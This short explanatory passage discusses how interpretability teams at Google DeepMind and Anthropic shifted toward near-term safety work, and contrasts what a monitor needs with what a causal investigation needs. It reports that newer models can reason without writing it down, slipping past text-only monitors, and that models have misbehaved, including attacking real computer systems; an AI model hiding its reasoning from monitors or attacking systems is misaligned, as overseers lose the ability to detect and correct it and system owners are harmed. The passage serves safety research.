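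Two leading interpretability teams now focus less on complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. That team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

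One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the text may miss problems. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems. These reasons support changing priorities but don't imply that mechanisms are unimportant.

A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the misbehaviour, so it could track a alone as long as a and b carry the same information. An investigator looking for the cause needs to know about both, because either may be enough on its own to produce the misbehaviour, in which case fixing only a will not stop it.
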